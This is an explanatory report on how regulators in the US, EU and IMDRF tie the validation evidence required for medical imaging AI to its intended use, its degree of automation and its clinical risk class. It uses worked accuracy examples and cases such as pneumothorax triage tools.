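# How validation requirements for medical imaging AI depend on intended use, automation and clinical risk

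## What is imaging AI, and what does it mean to validate it?

Imaging AI is software that uses machine learning to process or interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and ultrasound. Developers train it on large collections of past images, and it then produces an output for each new image, such as a cleaner picture, a measurement, an alert, a probability of cancer or a paragraph of text. A wrong output can delay or misdirect a patient's care, so the United States and the European Union regulate the software as a medical device and require manufacturers to gather evidence that it works before selling it. The amount of evidence required depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to do, how far a clinician checks the result, and how much harm an error could do.

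Imaging AI predates the recent attention to AI. In 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved a semi-automated reader of cervical smear slides that used neural networks, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), by the FDA scientists Petrick, Chen and colleagues. The agency has since authorised more than 1,400 AI devices, most of them in radiology, including 331 in 2025, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. US law exempts some decision-support software from device rules, but not software meant to analyse a medical image, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin noted in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

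### The roles between scanner and report

A scan normally goes from the scanner to a worklist, then to a reader (the clinician who interprets the image, usually a radiologist), who writes a report. Software can act at any point in this process.

| Role | What the software produces | What the reader still does | What a wrong output does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the image | Guidance for taking the scan, or a cleaner image | Reads the improved image | Hides a real finding or adds a false one |
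| Measuring or outlining | A volume or length, or a border around an organ or lesion | Checks the border and interprets the number | Skews a size that guides treatment |
| Flagging (computer-aided triage, CADt) | An alert that a scan may show something urgent | Reads every scan, the flagged ones first | Leaves an urgent scan in the queue, or moves others down it |
| Marking (computer-aided detection, CADe) | A mark on a suspicious spot | Reads the whole image and accepts or rejects each mark | Distracts the reader, or reassures where it should not |
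| Scoring (computer-aided diagnosis, CADx) | A probability or category for a finding | Weighs the score against their own judgement | Tips a decision about biopsy the wrong way |
| Drafting | Text for some or all of the report | Edits and signs it | Puts a false statement in the record if the reader overlooks it |
| Reporting alone (autonomous AI) | A final result for some or all images | Nothing, for those images | Reaches the patient unchecked |

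These roles can overlap. Some products both mark and score (CADe/x), and one underlying model can serve several roles. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, gives the example of a thermometer in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). The same model can give a temperature in degrees, a category such as "subnormal" or "fever", or just a positive or negative, and each output calls for a different evaluation. Similarly, a cancer model's score can move a scan up the worklist, appear on the radiologist's screen, or be used to rule out the need for a radiologist to read the scan. The role is set by the intended use, which is the manufacturer's formal statement of what the software is for. Petrick and colleagues write that this statement helps to determine both the regulatory route and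 the data that the FDA needs to see.

Much of what regulators count as imaging AI does not diagnose anything. The FDA added 211 devices to its public list in July 2025, and about 81% were radiology products, as Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The most common type was automated image processing, with 58 clearances. *The clinician-AI interface*, a survey of tools that help clinicians interpret images, excluded that type from its count. Totals of "AI devices" are therefore a poor guide to how many tools influence a diagnosis.

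### Measuring accuracy

Scoring a tool means comparing its output with a reference standard, the best available answer for each case, such as a biopsy result, the patient's later history or the verdict of an expert panel. Many papers call this "ground truth". *PRIME 2.0* (2025), a checklist for AI research on heart imaging by Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues, recommends "reference standard" instead, because human annotations carry uncertainty. Errors in the reference standard can distort a tool's scores. If an expert panel wrongly labels two benign lesions as cancers, a perfect tool will seem to miss two cancers.

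Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool classifies as positive. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool classifies as negative.

If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity tests 1,000 patients, 1% of whom have the disease, it finds nine of the ten ill patients and misses one. It clears 891 of the 990 healthy patients and raises a false alarm on the other 99. Nine of its 108 positive results are right, so its positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are true) is about 8%. Its negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are true) is 891/892, or 99.9%. This second figure makes the tool look better than it is, because a program that called everybody healthy would already be right 99% of the time.

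The general formula for the positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

and prevalence does a lot of the work in it. Move the same tool to a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease. Among 1,000 patients it now finds 270 of 300 and raises 70 false alarms, and its positive predictive value climbs to 79%, although nobody has touched the software.

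Sensitivity and specificity do not change with prevalence in this way. Petrick and colleagues point out that developers can therefore enrich a test set with diseased cases, provided the enrichment changes only the ratio of diseased to healthy cases. If the tumours in the test set are also larger or more obvious than those in the clinic, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

Most models produce a score, and the manufacturer chooses the threshold, called the operating point, above which the score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is one minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient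 without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

The AUC is a convenient but incomplete summary. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow two bell curves of equal width, the tool in the example has an AUC of about 0.965. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that the FDA sets a minimum AUC of 0.95 for software that prioritises scans with suspicious lesions. The tool would meet that minimum, but at 1% prevalence eleven of every twelve of its alarms would be false.

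All of these figures are also estimates from a sample. The EQUATOR Network's *Estimates of accuracy*, part of a reporting guideline for diagnostic studies, recommends giving 95% confidence intervals and notes the risk of over-optimism when estimates are imprecise. Finding nine of ten cases gives an interval of roughly 60% to 98% for sensitivity. Finding 90 of 100 narrows it to about 83% to 94%, but at 1% prevalence, collecting 100 cases requires about 10,000 scans, which is why enriched test sets are tempting.

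Sensitivity and specificity are often the wrong measures for an outlining tool, because what matters is how well two shapes agree. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* lists two common measures of this agreement. The Dice coefficient is twice the overlap of the two shapes divided by the sum of their sizes, and the Hausdorff distance measures the largest gap between their borders.

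### Why the same accuracy suits one role and not another

If the 90%/90% tool is used to triage the 1,000 patients, it moves 108 scans to the front of the queue, 99 of them unnecessarily, so other patients wait somewhat longer. The one ill patient it misses may also wait a little longer than without the software, but a radiologist still reads the scan.

As a marking tool, it is more of a nuisance, because someone has to review and dismiss 99 false marks. The radiologist may still find the missed case, but only if they search the unmarked image as carefully as before. Regulators use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too heavily on the software. Because of this bias, the accuracy of the software and the accuracy of the person using it are separate quantities.

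If the tool reports normal scans without a radiologist, 892 patients receive an all-clear that no clinician has checked, and one of them is ill. A manufacturer could make this safer by moving the operating point. Under the bell-curve assumption, raising sensitivity to 99% would lower specificity to about 59%. In 10,000 patients, the tool would then miss one case instead of ten and clear about 5,900 healthy patients instead of 8,910. Radiologists would read the remaining 4,100 or so scans. That trade-off might be reasonable for software that only signs off normal scans, but the same setting would be nearly useless for a marking tool because it would put a false mark on about four in ten healthy scans.

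So the performance that counts as good enough varies between devices. IMDRF lists considerations for judging it: how serious the condition is, whether earlier screening or later confirmation can catch errors, and whether the output can trigger an intervention without further clinical oversight. Some types of device have a numerical minimum, like the 0.95 above, but many have none.

### What "validation" means

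"Validation" is a confusing word because its meaning varies by field. Machine-learning engineers often use it to mean tuning, in which they hold back some of the development data and use it to choose between settings. Many researchers use it to mean a test on images from another hospital. In device regulation it means objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. IMDRF recommends that developers either avoid using the word for tuning or make clear which sense they mean.

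External validation tests whether an algorithm still performs well on data from outside its training environment. Even a good result doesn't validate a device in the regulatory sense, because clinical evaluation covers the whole device, including its user and the workflow around it. Published studies often lack even external validation. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on broad data, to medical images. The review could confirm independent external validation in 24.5% of them. Only ten studies reported on calibration (whether about one in five patients given a 20% risk have the disease) or uncertainty (the model's confidence in its output).

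The most widely shared account of clinical evaluation is IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), which divides it into three parts, each addressing a question. The document covers software that performs a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, so it does not formally cover AI built into a scanner. Software that reports the volume of a lung nodule on CT can illustrate the three parts.

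1. Valid clinical association, also called scientific validity: does the output have an accepted link to the condition? For the nodule tool, this means evidence that volume, or growth in volume, bears on the chance of cancer. A manufacturer can often rely on published studies and professional guidelines here. A new kind of output, or a familiar one in a new population, needs more.
2. Analytical validation, also called technical validation: does the software process its input correctly and produce accurate, reliable and precise output? The nodule tool must measure the right volume, and get the same answer when it measures the same scan again.
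3. Clinical validation, also called clinical performance: does use of that output achieve the intended purpose in the target population, in the context of care? The nodule tool may measure perfectly and still fail here, for instance if doctors cannot act on the number it gives them.

IMDRF expects all three for all such software. For the third part, a manufacturer may cite existing studies of the same intended use, extrapolate from studies of a different use if it can justify the extrapolation, or collect new clinical data. This part includes sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values, along with measures closer to how much patients gain, such as the number of patients a doctor must treat for one to benefit.

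These are harmonised principles with no legal force. The European Commission publishes guidance on clinical evidence for software that draws on them. The latest IMDRF progress report (2026) lists the EU, the United States, Australia, China, Brazil, Singapore and Switzerland among those that say they follow the 2017 document in full, while the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Russia say they follow it in part. The FDA withdrew its own edition of the document on 7 January 2026, as Sheppard Mullin reported, but the United States was still listed as a full implementer eight months later. The practical effect of the withdrawal is hard to judge. The testing requirements for most American imaging tools come from special controls, which are the requirements that regulations attach to each type of moderate-risk device, and withdrawing a guidance document does not change those.

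### Who asks for evidence, and when

Journals and professional societies usually provide the first guidance on validating a tool, while it is still a research project, but they cannot keep a product off the market. A heart-imaging journal commissioned the *PRIME 2.0* checklist for papers, and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine has published best practices for computer-aided diagnosis.

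In the United States, one centre within the FDA reviews devices before sale. In the EU, national authorities designate private assessors, called notified bodies, to certify devices, and there are around 40 of them, according to *The lucent yet opaque challenge*. An American manufacturer can usually argue that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a route that European law does not offer.

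The hospital comes last, with the narrower question of whether the tool works at its own site. IMDRF notes that scanner models, patient demographics and local health policies can all change performance, and it recommends checks before widespread use. One such check is silent testing, in which the software runs on live cases but clinicians cannot see its output. After that, the manufacturer has to keep collecting data for as long as the product is in use.

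### Effort in proportion to risk

IMDRF wants the evaluation and any independent review to match the software's risk, which it sorts into four categories by how serious the condition is and how much the output contributes to the decision. For some low-risk software, where national law allows, the manufacturer may declare its own evidence adequate. Independent review matters more when the software diagnoses or treats a serious or critical condition, or drives the management of a critical one.

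Human oversight fits this scheme less neatly than risk does. A clinician who checks every output can catch errors, so the software alone may not need to be as accurate. But then the clinician's use of the software needs testing too. Petrick and colleagues write that where a clinician has to interact with the device or interpret its output, the FDA generally requires an assessment with those users. This is usually a reader study, which compares how well clinicians read the same cases with and without the software. Standalone testing, which scores the software by itself, is cheaper and can be run on a large number of cases. A tool that supports a human decision can therefore face a more laborious study than one that only reorders a worklist, even when its errors are easier to catch.

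A manufacturer that cannot produce the evidence for one of IMDRF's three parts can collect more data or change the software. IMDRF also suggests the cheaper option of changing the intended use to one that the available evidence supports.

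## How does the intended-use statement decide what must be shown?

A manufacturer can sometimes change a product's intended use by rewriting a sentence or two, because regulators judge the product against what the manufacturer claims for it. The Indian company Qure.ai's qXR-PTX-PE shows how much depends on the wording. The product checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and can collapse the lung, and for pleural effusion, in which fluid collects in the same space. The FDA cleared it in August 2023 through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate.

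### The parts of a statement

The statement is five sentences long, and most of its phrases correspond to tests that Qure.ai reported. The table also uses the fuller product description in the same document.

| Part | qXR-PTX-PE | What it settled in the testing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Pneumothorax and pleural effusion | A test set for each: 613 scans for pneumothorax (201 positive) and 1,070 for effusion (344 positive) |
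| Patients | Adults | For pneumothorax, patients aged 22 to over 85, with an AUC of at least 0.986 in each of four age bands |
| Image | Frontal chest X-ray | X-rays from several manufacturers' machines |
| User | Radiologists and other clinicians qualified to read chest X-rays | Nothing here, but in a reader study this line decides who the readers are |
| Output | One result for the whole scan | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC per scan |
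| Moment in the workflow | In the worklist, alongside normal reading | The delay before the flag appears, 10 seconds on average |
| Limiting phrases | Does not direct attention to parts of the image; not for clinical decisions on its own | No test of location, and no reported study of readers using the tool |

The intended-use statement also determines the comparator and the reference standard. Qure.ai claimed the same role as its predicate, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, so its tool was compared with the predicate's results. For pneumothorax, the new tool had an AUC of 0.989 and the predicate 0.963, but the two companies used different test sets, so the difference means little. Three thoracic radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, supplied the reference standard. Their judgement is a suitable standard for a triage tool, which only has to bring forward the scans that a radiologist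 would want to see early, but it would be a weak one for a tool intended to find what radiologists miss.

A small change in how the statement defines the condition can change the validation results. Innolitics' *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax*, a database copy of another product's FDA summary, gives a statement that covers only pneumothoraces of 5 mm or larger. A third triage tool in the Innolitics database covers only "moderate to large" ones on X-rays taken in acute settings. Under either statement, missing a 3 mm pneumothorax no longer counts as an error. The same software can score a higher sensitivity under the narrower wording, so comparing products by sensitivity can be misleading.

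At least in the UK, a vague intended-use statement can increase the evidence a manufacturer must provide. *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023), from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), warns that if a statement leaves the population open, the agency will assume the largest one possible and expect evidence for all of it. It adds that a claim nobody could test in a study is probably the wrong claim. In an illustrative case from the guidance, software is meant to help general practitioners spot gallbladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. The manufacturer's data come from specialist radiographers at one centre, using one type of scanner, and from patients aged 43 to 79, most of them women. The manufacturer has to run a new study with general practitioners and restrict the tool to ages 45 to 75, and the tool reaches the market two years late.

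### One algorithm, five statements

Suppose a company has an algorithm that gives every chest X-ray a score for pneumothorax. It could sell that algorithm under five different statements.

When used as an urgent flag, the algorithm moves suspicious X-rays up the worklist. The most important error is a missed pneumothorax, which leaves the scan in the ordinary queue until a radiologist reads it and can catch the miss. The study has to show whether the software picks the right scans quickly enough to shorten the wait. A standalone test covers most of this. Zebra Medical Vision also measured waiting time for its pneumothorax flag, HealthPNX. According to Innolitics, the mean time to triage was 8 minutes with the tool and 69 minutes on a first-come, first-served basis. That result does not show whether anyone's diagnosis became more accurate.

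If the software instead draws a box around the suspected air, the reader sees its output while interpreting the image. The most serious error is now a pneumothorax that the software misses, because only the reader can catch it and automation bias may lead them to miss it too. So the study must test whether clinicians find more pneumothoraces with the marks than without them, and how many false alarms result.

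In January 2026 the FDA cleared Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, which highlights suspicious regions on chest X-rays and sorts them into six categories. The company named radiologists, emergency physicians and family doctors as the users, and all three groups took part in its reader study. Eighteen readers read 301 cases with and without the software. With it, their score on a measure that rewards marking the right spot and penalises false marks rose from 0.689 to 0.751 (1 is perfect), and false positives fell from 0.42 to 0.33 per image. The software's standalone AUC was between 0.88 and 0.92 in four of the six categories. Qure.ai's triage tool had to exceed 0.95, but a marking tool can be useful at a lower AUC if its readers do better with it.

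The company could also display the score, say an 82% probability of pneumothorax. The worst error would then be a confident but wrong number. A low one could lead an emergency doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, and a high one could lead to an unnecessary chest drain. The doctor can catch the error only by overruling the number or ordering another scan. Whether the percentages are accurate becomes a separate question. Phuntsho and colleagues similarly distinguish classification, which raises questions of calibration and clinically relevant thresholds, from detection, which raises questions of location and false-positive burden. For a diagnostic score, three radiologists looking at the same X-ray would also be a less convincing reference standard than a CT scan, which shows small pneumothoraces better.

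Under a fourth statement, the software would draft the report. The dangerous error is then a false sentence, such as "no pneumothorax", that the radiologist signs. The only check is the radiologist comparing the text with the image. The study must show that signed reports are at least as accurate with the draft as without it when radiologists work at their normal speed. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported that Aidoc's First Read had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, and the company statement *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another in November. The designation speeds up a company's dealings with the agency but does not permit it to sell the product.

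The company could not use this algorithm to support the fifth claim, reporting normal X-rays with no reader, because it detects only pneumothorax. A normal chest X-ray must also be free of tumours, pneumonia, broken ribs and anything else a radiologist would have reported. Missing any of these could harm the patient, and nobody would notice the error until the patient had another scan or got worse. The study therefore has to count the abnormal X-rays the software wrongly clears and compare that with the number radiologists miss. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* makes the same contrast for mammography, where software used as a second reader may need a different study from software whose results no radiologist reviews.

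### Software that only improves the picture

Image-enhancement and reconstruction software has no obvious place on this list, because it makes no claim about disease. Manufacturers often build it into the scanner, and its intended use is usually stated very generally, as producing images of the body. In June 2026, for example, Subtle Medical announced clearance of software to reduce noise and make faint objects easier to detect "across CT imaging" (Imaging Technology News, *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software*, 2026).

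In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues at the FDA (2026) explain how the agency reviews such products. Manufacturers support general indications with laboratory measurements and overall ratings of image quality, and generally do not supply results for particular clinical tasks. The paper gives three reasons. First, the FDA wants to ask for consistent evidence within a product type as technology advances. Second, requiring a clinical study of every possible task would conflict with the "least burdensome" principle, under which the agency should ask for no more than it needs. Third, quantitative measurements may be able to substitute for clinical testing.

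The third reason looks the weakest, partly because of the paper's own examples. In one, the researchers added an artificial lesion to a brain MRI and reconstructed the image from progressively less data. At eight-fold acceleration, the lesion vanished from both the conventional and the AI reconstruction. The conventional image looked poor enough to warn a radiologist, but the AI image looked fine. The AI image also had less error, by one standard measure, than a conventional image at four-fold acceleration that still showed the lesion. Delfino and colleagues themselves call for measurements that could reliably replace clinical tests.

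In one CT study, three readers looked for cancer that had spread to the liver. They rated low-dose scans with AI reconstruction slightly higher for quality than standard-dose scans, at 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5, but found only 136 of 161 lesions on them, compared with 159 on the standard scans. The study cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the lower dose, but hospitals may well use the two together, since a lower dose is one of the technology's main attractions. A radiologist can dismiss a false mark but has no way to notice a lesion that the software has smoothed away.

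A manufacturer can volunteer evidence for a specific task and add that task to its statement. FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) sets out when such a claim goes beyond a general clearance. It ranks diagnostic claims on four levels:

1. measuring something, or producing an image
2. naming a population or part of the body
3. naming a clinical use, such as screening
4. claiming an effect on patients' outcomes, such as fewer deaths

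In the guidance's example, a manufacturer could add tendons and nerves to the stated uses of an ultrasound device cleared for evaluating soft tissue, and the device would remain substantially equivalent. A claim that the device helps distinguish benign from malignant breast lesions fell outside the general use, because a false negative could delay a biopsy.

### Claiming less than the software can do

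These requirements give companies a reason to claim the role that needs the least evidence. Qure.ai's triage summary reports no reader study, while its marking tool needed one with 18 readers. The FDA reviewed the triage tool in 144 days, according to Innolitics, and cleared the marking tool 206 days after the date on its submission. Two products cannot establish a pattern, and the marking tool covered far more findings. Modest claims are not improper, and the MHRA encourages companies to start with a specific purpose and expand it as evidence arrives. The problem arises when a company sells a product for a larger role than its evidence supports.

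In the US, FDA reviewers normally take the intended use from the proposed labelling, including promotional material. If they think another use is reasonably likely and could cause harm, FDA's *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices* (2002) lets the agency require a warning in the labelling unless the company redesigns the device. Later products that use the device as their predicate inherit the warning.

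After clearance, a device's intended use depends on the company's "objective intent", which can be shown by advertising, statements by its representatives and the product's design, under the rule quoted in FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*. Hogan Lovells' *Promoting Devices for Specific Indications Based Upon a General Clearance* describes a surgical device cleared for keyhole operations such as gallbladder removal. When the company promoted it for removing the prostate, the FDA alleged a new intended use that needed its own clearance. The FDA's letter to Qure.ai about qXR-Detect states that making a major change to the intended use without a new submission amounts to "adulteration and misbranding". But a company's knowledge that clinicians use its device in an unapproved way is not enough by itself to prove intent, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2022).

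The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also counts promotional and sales material when it defines a device's intended purpose. It forbids advertising that suggests uses outside the purpose the manufacturer had assessed, and it requires manufacturers to manage the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of correct use. Some European statements are much more specific than others. The CE wording in Grand Challenge's *BriefCase*, an entry in an online catalogue of radiology AI, specifies adults, chest X-rays, trained specialists and the flagging of suspected pneumothorax. Grand Challenge's *Vara* covers a mammography product whose CE statement says that it "aids in assessing" breast images and supports machine-readable reports. The entry also lists the vendor's suggested uses, which range from reordering the worklist to "AI-only diagnosis". A catalogue entry is not a label,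 and the full instructions may be more precise, but "aids in assessing" alone could describe a mark on the image, a score or a draft report, which need different studies.

### When clinicians go beyond the statement

These rules bind manufacturers, but US clinicians may use a device outside its labelled indications, as BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software* noted. The article concerned software that flags large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a major brain artery that can cause a stroke. FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (April 2022) warned health care providers that some of them might not realise these tools only prioritise scans. An unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and some tools were not designed or tested for every artery in the brain.

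Vivek Bansal, a doctor cited in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, suggested that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing under tight time constraints. Over-reliance is understandable, but it makes the software's misses more serious. If a radiologist reads every scan, a missed blockage delays the patient's care. If the stroke team instead treats the lack of a flag as an all-clear, the software is ruling out disease without a radiologist, on evidence gathered for a triage tool.

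The FDA responded by reminding providers of the intended use, working with manufacturers to inform users, and continuing to study how the tools perform in practice. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants in a February 2026 workshop on products built on large language models thought simple disclaimers offered too little protection and wanted manufacturers to build in technical safeguards. Qure.ai's triage tool has such a safeguard. It draws nothing on the original X-ray, so users cannot easily use it as a marking tool. It is harder to stop users from taking a missing flag as reassurance, because any tool that flags some scans makes the others look safer.

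## How is a clinical role turned into a risk class?

A device's risk class determines how closely outsiders examine the evidence before sale. In the EU, a manufacturer can certify a class I product itself but needs a notified body for anything higher. The class depends largely on the intended-use statement, so the wording that separates a triage flag from a diagnosis matters here too. Each country has its own classes, but several regulators draw on a grid that IMDRF published in 2014.

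### The IMDRF grid

The grid in IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) has two axes. One is the patient's situation:

- **Critical:** accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration.
- **Serious:** accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, such as a biopsy, or timely treatment matters to limit irreversible long-term effects. Treatment is not normally urgent.
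- **Non-serious:** accuracy is important but not critical, and the condition needs only minor treatment.

The other factor is how significant the software's information is to the decision. Software "treats or diagnoses" if clinicians will act on its output immediately or soon, and IMDRF includes screening for and detecting a disease in this category. It "drives clinical management" if it guides the next test or treatment by aiding a diagnosis, triaging patients or identifying early signs of disease. It "informs" if it only sets out options or gathers information, without triggering action soon.

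| Situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact, and each step down either axis of the grid lowers the category by one, to a minimum of I. Software for several conditions takes the highest category that applies to any of them. IMDRF describes the grid as a common vocabulary with no regulatory force of its own.

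In IMDRF's imaging examples, software that distinguishes a stroke caused by a clot from one caused by bleeding, so that doctors can choose a treatment, is in category IV. So is software that determines whether a skin lesion is malignant. Software that only photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, as one input to a doctor's diagnosis, is in category III. A 3D reconstruction of a CT scan that helps a doctor place a catheter in the lung is in category II, and software that counts cells on digital slides is in category I.

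The pneumothorax flag belongs in category III, because triage counts as driving management and a collapsed lung can be fatal. Software that reports normal chest X-rays without a human reader belongs in category IV, because a normal report is a diagnosis and some of the conditions it rules out are life-threatening.

Marking and scoring tools are harder to classify. Software that marks possible cancers on a mammogram detects a disease, which IMDRF lists under "diagnose", but it also aids a radiologist's diagnosis, which IMDRF lists under "drive". Breast cancer is life-threatening, which suggests a "critical" situation, but it usually develops slowly enough to fit the description of "serious", which also mentions unnecessary biopsies. Depending on those two choices, the same tool could fall into category II, III or IV.

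### Where automation fits

The IMDRF grid has no axis for automation. IMDRF lists the user's reliance on the output and ability to notice errors in it among the factors that affect patient safety, but leaves both out of the category on the grounds that the intended use identifies only some of these factors. A stroke tool whose diagnosis a neuroradiologist checks against the scan is in category IV, and so is one that sends the patient straight to treatment.

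Oversight affects the risk class indirectly. IMDRF defines a serious situation partly as one in which the user has time to catch a mistake, and it raises a serious situation to critical when lay people will use the software without specialist support. But neither provision distinguishes a radiologist who reads every image from one who reads only the images that the software passes on.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds the missing description. Among the features a manufacturer should consider describing is the degree of autonomy, which has four levels:

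1. Non-autonomous: a user considers the output when making a decision.
2. Supervised: the output takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can intervene.
3. Conditionally autonomous: the output takes effect without a user in some cases only. IMDRF's example is software that filters out normal findings and sends abnormal ones to a clinician.
4. Autonomous: the output affects the next clinical step with no user involved.

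The third level describes most proposals for AI that reports normal scans. One of the document's worked examples of this level is software that searches health records for people with prediabetes. A clinician reviews everyone the software flags but never hears about the patients below its threshold, so the harm from a miss is delayed and hard to trace. IMDRF still rates the overall risk as fairly low because prediabetes is not dangerous in the short term and other routine care may catch it, but neither reason would apply to a missed lung tumour.

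IMDRF also recommends setting the probability of software failure to 1 and then estimating how likely the failure is to cause harm. For an imaging tool, that depends largely on whether a reader would notice the failure. However, the 2025 document supplements the 2014 grid without replacing it, and it assigns no categories. A regulator can take autonomy into account, but the document does not specify how much autonomy should raise the class.

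### The American classes

US law sorts devices into three classes by how much regulatory control they need. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, labelling rules and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls. Class III is for devices whose safety and effectiveness those controls cannot reasonably assure, typically because the device sustains life or carries a potentially unreasonable risk of injury. The FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces the IMDRF grid of situations and roles as a possible framework, but the grid does not set a device's legal class.

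There are three main routes to market:

- **510(k) clearance**, the usual route for class II. The new device must have the same intended use as its predicate, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.
- **De Novo**, for a new type of device with no predicate. The manufacturer argues that general or special controls can manage the risk. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new class I or II device type, and later products can use the first one as their predicate.
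- **Premarket approval (PMA)**, for class III. The manufacturer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies, and cannot rely on equivalence to another product.

A device with no predicate is in class III by default until the FDA decides otherwise, so novelty can raise the class even when the risk is modest. The FDA can also lower the class with experience, as it did in 2020 when it moved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, which originally required premarket approval, to class II. It can also exempt a class II type from 510(k) review, as a petition on radiology AI has requested.

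Most imaging AI is now in class II, including triage flags, marking tools and cancer scores, so the class alone is a poor guide to the testing required. An outlining tool and a cancer score can share a class and a regulatory route while their special controls require quite different studies.

Some medical software avoids the classes altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device, provided it meets four conditions:

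1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or similar source.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they do not primarily rely on it.

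Software that analyses scans fails the first condition, even if its output comes with a good explanation and a radiologist checks it carefully. Software that reads the radiologist's finished report and suggests a follow-up interval from a published guideline might pass all four, because its input is text. The distinction makes some sense, since a doctor can compare a recommendation with the guideline but can't retrace how a neural network turned pixels into a score. But the rule is crude, because it treats a simple measurement on an image the same way as a cancer diagnosis.

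### Rule 11 in the EU

The EU has four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. AI that controls a scanner or influences its use takes the scanner's class, unless another rule gives a higher one. For most other software the class comes from Rule 11 of the MDR, which works like this:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions starts in class IIa.
- It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention.
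- It moves to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

The law firm Gleiss Lutz writes that virtually no medical device software falls in class I under the rule's present wording, and the consultancy Johner Institute finds that only a few prevention and monitoring apps could qualify. Imaging AI that contributes to a diagnosis is always in class IIa or higher.

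How much higher the class goes is less clear, because the test depends on the decision and not on the software's share in it. On a literal reading, most tools for stroke or cancer would be in class III, since a wrong decision about either can be fatal. The European guidance MDCG 2019-11 softens this with a table that maps the IMDRF grid to EU classes. Greenlight Guru's *SaMD classification* describes this mapping as the grid's main practical use. The table below shows the mapping and the cells that might change under a reform proposed in December 2025.

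| Situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa (perhaps I after reform) | IIa (perhaps I after reform) |

### The proposed revision

The European Commission proposed the reform after an evaluation found that the device rules had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a summary for the European Parliament. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the evaluation also found "unnecessary up-classification" of some software, particularly software that contributed only indirectly to a clinical decision. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists software among the devices whose risk class it would lower.

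The new Rule 11 would make class I the starting point and then list exceptions. Software would be in:

- class III if its output is for a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration
- class IIb if its output is for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or drives management in a critical one
- class IIa if its output is for a non-serious situation, drives management in a serious one, or informs management in a critical or serious one.

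Commentators disagree about how the proposed change would affect the classification of medical software. deGRANDSON's *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, a commercial blog post, predicts that the vast majority of medical software would move to class I and need no notified body. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) also describes the change as widening the lower classes. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), from COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging companies, argues that class I would be practically empty. It points out that software for a non-serious situation is in class IIa under the third exception, and that the highest class applies when several parts of a rule apply. Software for critical, serious and non-serious situations would then all be in class IIa or above.

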